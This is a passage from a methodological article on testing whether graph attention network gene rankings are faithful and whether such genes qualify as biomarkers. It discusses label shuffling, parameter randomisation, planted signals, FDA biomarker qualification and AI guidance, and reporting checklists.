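|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | The graph or the measurements produce most of the ranking |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | The ranking is mostly noise |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | The ranking depends largely on the real diagnoses |

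A ranking that is mostly noise would pass a test that required only a low correlation with rankings from models trained on shuffled diagnoses. A low correlation also doesn't rule out confounders such as site, because ordinary shuffling breaks the link between site and diagnosis along with any link between genes and diagnosis.

The same runs can test single genes. If gene *j* has a score of *s<sub>j</sub>* in the real analysis, researchers can express it relative to that gene's own scores in the shuffled runs:

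$$z_j = \frac{s_j - \text{mean}_j^{\text{shuffled}}}{\text{SD}_j^{\text{shuffled}}}$$

A hub that scores highly in every run would have a *z* near 0. Testing 300 genes separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 5,999 shuffled runs, because the smallest possible p-value from n runs is 1/(n + 1). Comparing the real genes' *z* values with the highest *z* from each shuffled run, standardised in the same way, also accounts for the number of genes and may need only a few hundred runs.

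The near-infrared study of Alzheimer's disease came close to this standard by repeating its whole procedure on shuffled diagnoses. However, it tested the agreement between folds, not whether each connection scored higher than it would have with shuffled diagnoses.

### Randomising the parameters

The other test keeps the data and replaces the trained parameters with random ones. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes two versions, one that randomises all the parameters at once and one that randomises them in stages through the network. Researchers expect the explanations to change in both.

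Randomising layers from the output down is a poor choice for a GAT. The first layer's attention weights depend only on the input features, the graph and that layer's own parameters, so randomising the second layer and the final classifier would leave them unchanged. A researcher might then conclude that attention had failed the test, even though those weights could not have changed. The test has to randomise the parameters that compute attention in every layer used for the ranking.

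Researchers can also compute the ranking from several untrained networks, which takes almost no time. If the raw attention scores in these networks are close together, the attention weights will be nearly equal and the ranking will mostly reflect each gene's degree. Strong agreement between the trained and untrained rankings would then suggest that the top genes rank high because of the graph the researchers supplied rather than the training.

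*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises two objections to the staged version. First, explanations can score well because they contain random noise, even though the noise does not help describe the network. Second, randomising an image network from the output downwards only mildly changes certain statistics of its activity, so an explanation with little noise will still partly resemble the original. There is therefore no fixed amount by which a ranking should change. The test is better at exposing rankings that barely respond to training than at choosing between two rankings that do respond.

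*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adapted parameter randomisation to graph networks that forecast the weather. It tested explanations of one hurricane forecast, then of 50 randomly chosen targets and the 50 with the largest errors. One example might not be typical, so a medical study should also test more than a few chosen patients. These explanations used gradients, so the results do not carry over to attention weights. The study added deletion tests because a ranking can be sensitive to the parameters without being faithful.

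### Planting a signal

Researchers can also do the opposite of shuffling, which removes any real signal, by adding a signal and checking whether it ranks highly. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) gave the nodes of several benchmark graphs an extra yes-or-no feature, present in 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the others. They then retrained the networks and ranked the features with integrated gradients. The added feature ranked in the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine.

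A gene that separated patients from controls this well could be found without a neural network. But Sahoo and Mishra also tried weaker signals, down to a feature present in 60% of one class and 40% of the rest, and still found it in the top 20. In a gene study, researchers could raise the expression of a few random genes in patients only, retrain the GAT, and find the smallest change that its attention ranking detects. They should also try raising the expression of those genes in everyone, because an attention head that gives more weight to highly expressed genes may rank them higher even when they carry no information about the diagnosis.

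Integrated gradients found the planted features, but it was also one of the methods whose maps showed the digit after the model was trained on shuffled labels. A method can detect a strong signal and still highlight features unrelated to the labels, so both controls are needed.

Sahoo and Mishra also trained simple classifiers on the features their method selected and compared them with classifiers that used the most frequent features in each class. Their method did better on four of six datasets but worse on a network of physics authors, with an accuracy of 70.8% against 78.4%. For genes, the equivalent baseline would be a panel chosen by average expression or by an ordinary comparison between patients and controls.

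### From a gene to a usable measurement

A gene that passes all eight checks has a replicated association with the disease. Before anyone can rely on it, it also needs a reliable laboratory assay to measure it, a defined context of use, evidence of clinical validity, and an advantage over existing measures.

The FDA's biomarker qualification programme covers all four for markers used in drug development. Once the agency qualifies a marker, companies can use it for the stated purpose without each establishing its value. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* describes the process. A developer submits a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, which the FDA has six months to review, and finally the full evidence, which it has ten months to assess. Collecting the evidence takes additional time.

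The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2026), an outline for applicants, limits each letter to one context of use, stated in at most 500 characters. The statement gives the type of biomarker and its purpose, and may add the patients and the kind of study. In one of the agency's examples, the enzyme GLDH is a safety biomarker that helps doctors assess whether a drug has damaged the liver in trial participants whose usual liver tests are raised by muscle injury. The programme does not qualify markers for ordinary medical care, so a gene that helps doctors diagnose ADHD would fall outside it unless it also had a use in trials, such as selecting participants.

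The FDA asks applicants to describe the assay's specimen, collection and storage conditions, units, and limits of detection, and to provide either data showing that the measurement is accurate and repeatable or a plan for showing it. Applicants with a panel must list every component and explain how the score combines them. The agency doesn't count the detection method or algorithm as part of a biomarker's name, so an application for a gene found by a GAT would name the gene's RNA or protein, not the attention ranking. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists final guidance on validating biomarker assays, issued in April 2026.

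A marker's clinical validity depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a marker correctly identifies 80% of patients and 80% of healthy people. In a study with equal numbers of each, 80% of the positive results are correct. Among 1,000 people of whom 50 have the disease, the same marker gives 40 correct positives and 190 false ones, so only 17% of positive results are correct. A marker with a good AUC in a balanced study can therefore still give mostly false positives where the disease is less common. The FDA asks applicants for cut-offs, for factors other than the disease that could affect the marker, and for evidence that the marker relates to clinical outcomes.

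Applicants also have to explain the marker's advantages over existing standards. It might be less invasive, easier to reproduce, or better at improving predictions. To test whether it improves predictions, researchers can fit one model with the existing measures and another that adds the new marker, then compare the two in new patients.

The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Program Submission Frequently Asked Questions* states that published literature may sometimes be enough evidence, but that many applications also need data on the assay and on clinical validity. The literature has to concern the proposed use, which is a much stricter requirement than finding a gene's name in papers about the disease.

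### Does any official guidance cover explanations?

The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) recommends seven steps for companies that use AI to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company defines the question, the model's context of use and the risk, then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate.

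Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In the draft's example of high risk, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A GAT that only suggests which genes to measure next carries much less risk, because a mistake usually just wastes an experiment. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it often wouldn't cover an early search for candidate genes, but it could apply if a company later used the network's score to select patients for a trial.

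Several of the draft's recommendations would still improve attention studies. The FDA wants test data that are independent of the development data, for instance from another trial or health system, and confidence intervals for every performance measure. Companies must justify any overlap between development and testing, and choosing the best epoch on the test participants would count as overlap. The FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, but the remedy it offers is a detailed account of how the company developed the model. The draft includes no test for whether a feature ranking is faithful or stable.

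The recommendations were still a draft in late 2026. The FDA's list of guidance issued from January to 20 October 2026 has no final version, and its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still lists the document as a draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority.

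Reporting guidelines, by contrast, are meant to ensure that a paper gives readers enough detail to judge it. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models, including those based on machine learning. Its items include the source of the data, the sample size, missing values, how researchers built the model, and how well it performed. REMARK, from 2005, covers studies of prognostic markers in cancer. Researchers who follow it describe the specimens and the assay, explain how they chose any cut-off, and report the marker's effect alongside standard prognostic factors. Neither checklist requires researchers to test a model's explanations, so a study could follow both and still publish a ranking that depends entirely on degree.

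### What reviewers of brain studies recommend

Two reviews of brain imaging come closer to the checks in the table. Chan and colleagues call comparison with earlier papers subjective and inconsistent, and want new standards based on objective measures of robustness. They propose a framework that evaluates the attributions in a separate stage, after prediction and attribution.

In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) cover a wider range of networks and about 409 imaging studies. They warn that researchers often choose explanation methods without considering the methods' limitations. They also argue that a network with built-in explanations is not transparent in the way a small linear model is, and that researchers still need to validate those explanations after training. That argument applies directly to the claim that attention needs no further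 test because the network uses it to make the prediction.

In their reviews, Rahman and colleagues see value in checking during development whether a model's general patterns fit existing knowledge, while Chan and colleagues mainly worry about using such comparisons as evidence for a biomarker. Both positions are reasonable, because a mismatch can expose a mistake even though a match is only weak evidence for a biomarker.

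Chan and colleagues treat disagreement between attribution methods as a reason to doubt that the highlighted features represent the disorder, while Rahman and colleagues stress that each method has its own goals and assumptions, so one can rarely stand in for another. If attention and SHAP disagree, at least one of them may be unsuitable for the question, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The third check in the table therefore uses an intervention on the inputs instead of relying on agreement among attribution methods.

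### How much is enough for a hypothesis?

Researchers doing exploratory work may object that the full list is too much work. Few small teams can recruit an outside cohort before their first paper. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes the label test as extremely time-consuming, because a network trained on shuffled labels takes a long time to fit them and may need its own settings.

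The objection is fair for large imaging networks, but less so for many graph networks. Sahoo and Mishra trained each of theirs in under three minutes on a single graphics processor. At three minutes each, 150 shuffled and 20 real repetitions of a five-fold analysis would take about 43 hours. The shuffled runs only have to repeat the training procedure of the real runs, even if they don't memorise their labels. The same set of runs can be used for the performance, randomisation and stability checks.

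Before calling a gene a hypothesis, a study should show that the network beats its shuffled runs, that the ranking depends on the real diagnoses, and that the gene recurs across seeds and splits more often than expected by chance. It should also compare the ranking with degree, expression variance and the main recorded confounders, and most of this requires no further training. The simpler models and the intervention on the inputs can come later if the paper does not claim that attention improved the prediction or that the network relied on the gene. Independent statistics and an outside cohort can also come later. A study should use the term "candidate biomarker" only after the gene has passed the first seven checks, and "biomarker" only after it has also been confirmed in an outside cohort and has a validated use.

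A hypothesis also has to be specific enough for another laboratory to refute. A laboratory can test whether gene A's expression in blood is higher in children with ADHD than in controls of the same age and sex, but "Gene A is important in ADHD" is too vague to test. Attention weights do not show whether expression is higher or lower in ADHD, so the study also has to report the average expression in each group.

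Some exploratory studies will be too small to pass even the first check. The researchers can still report that they found no detectable signal and publish their data, which others can combine with later samples. They should not publish the network's top 20 genes as leads, because they have no evidence that those genes are better leads than 20 chosen at random.
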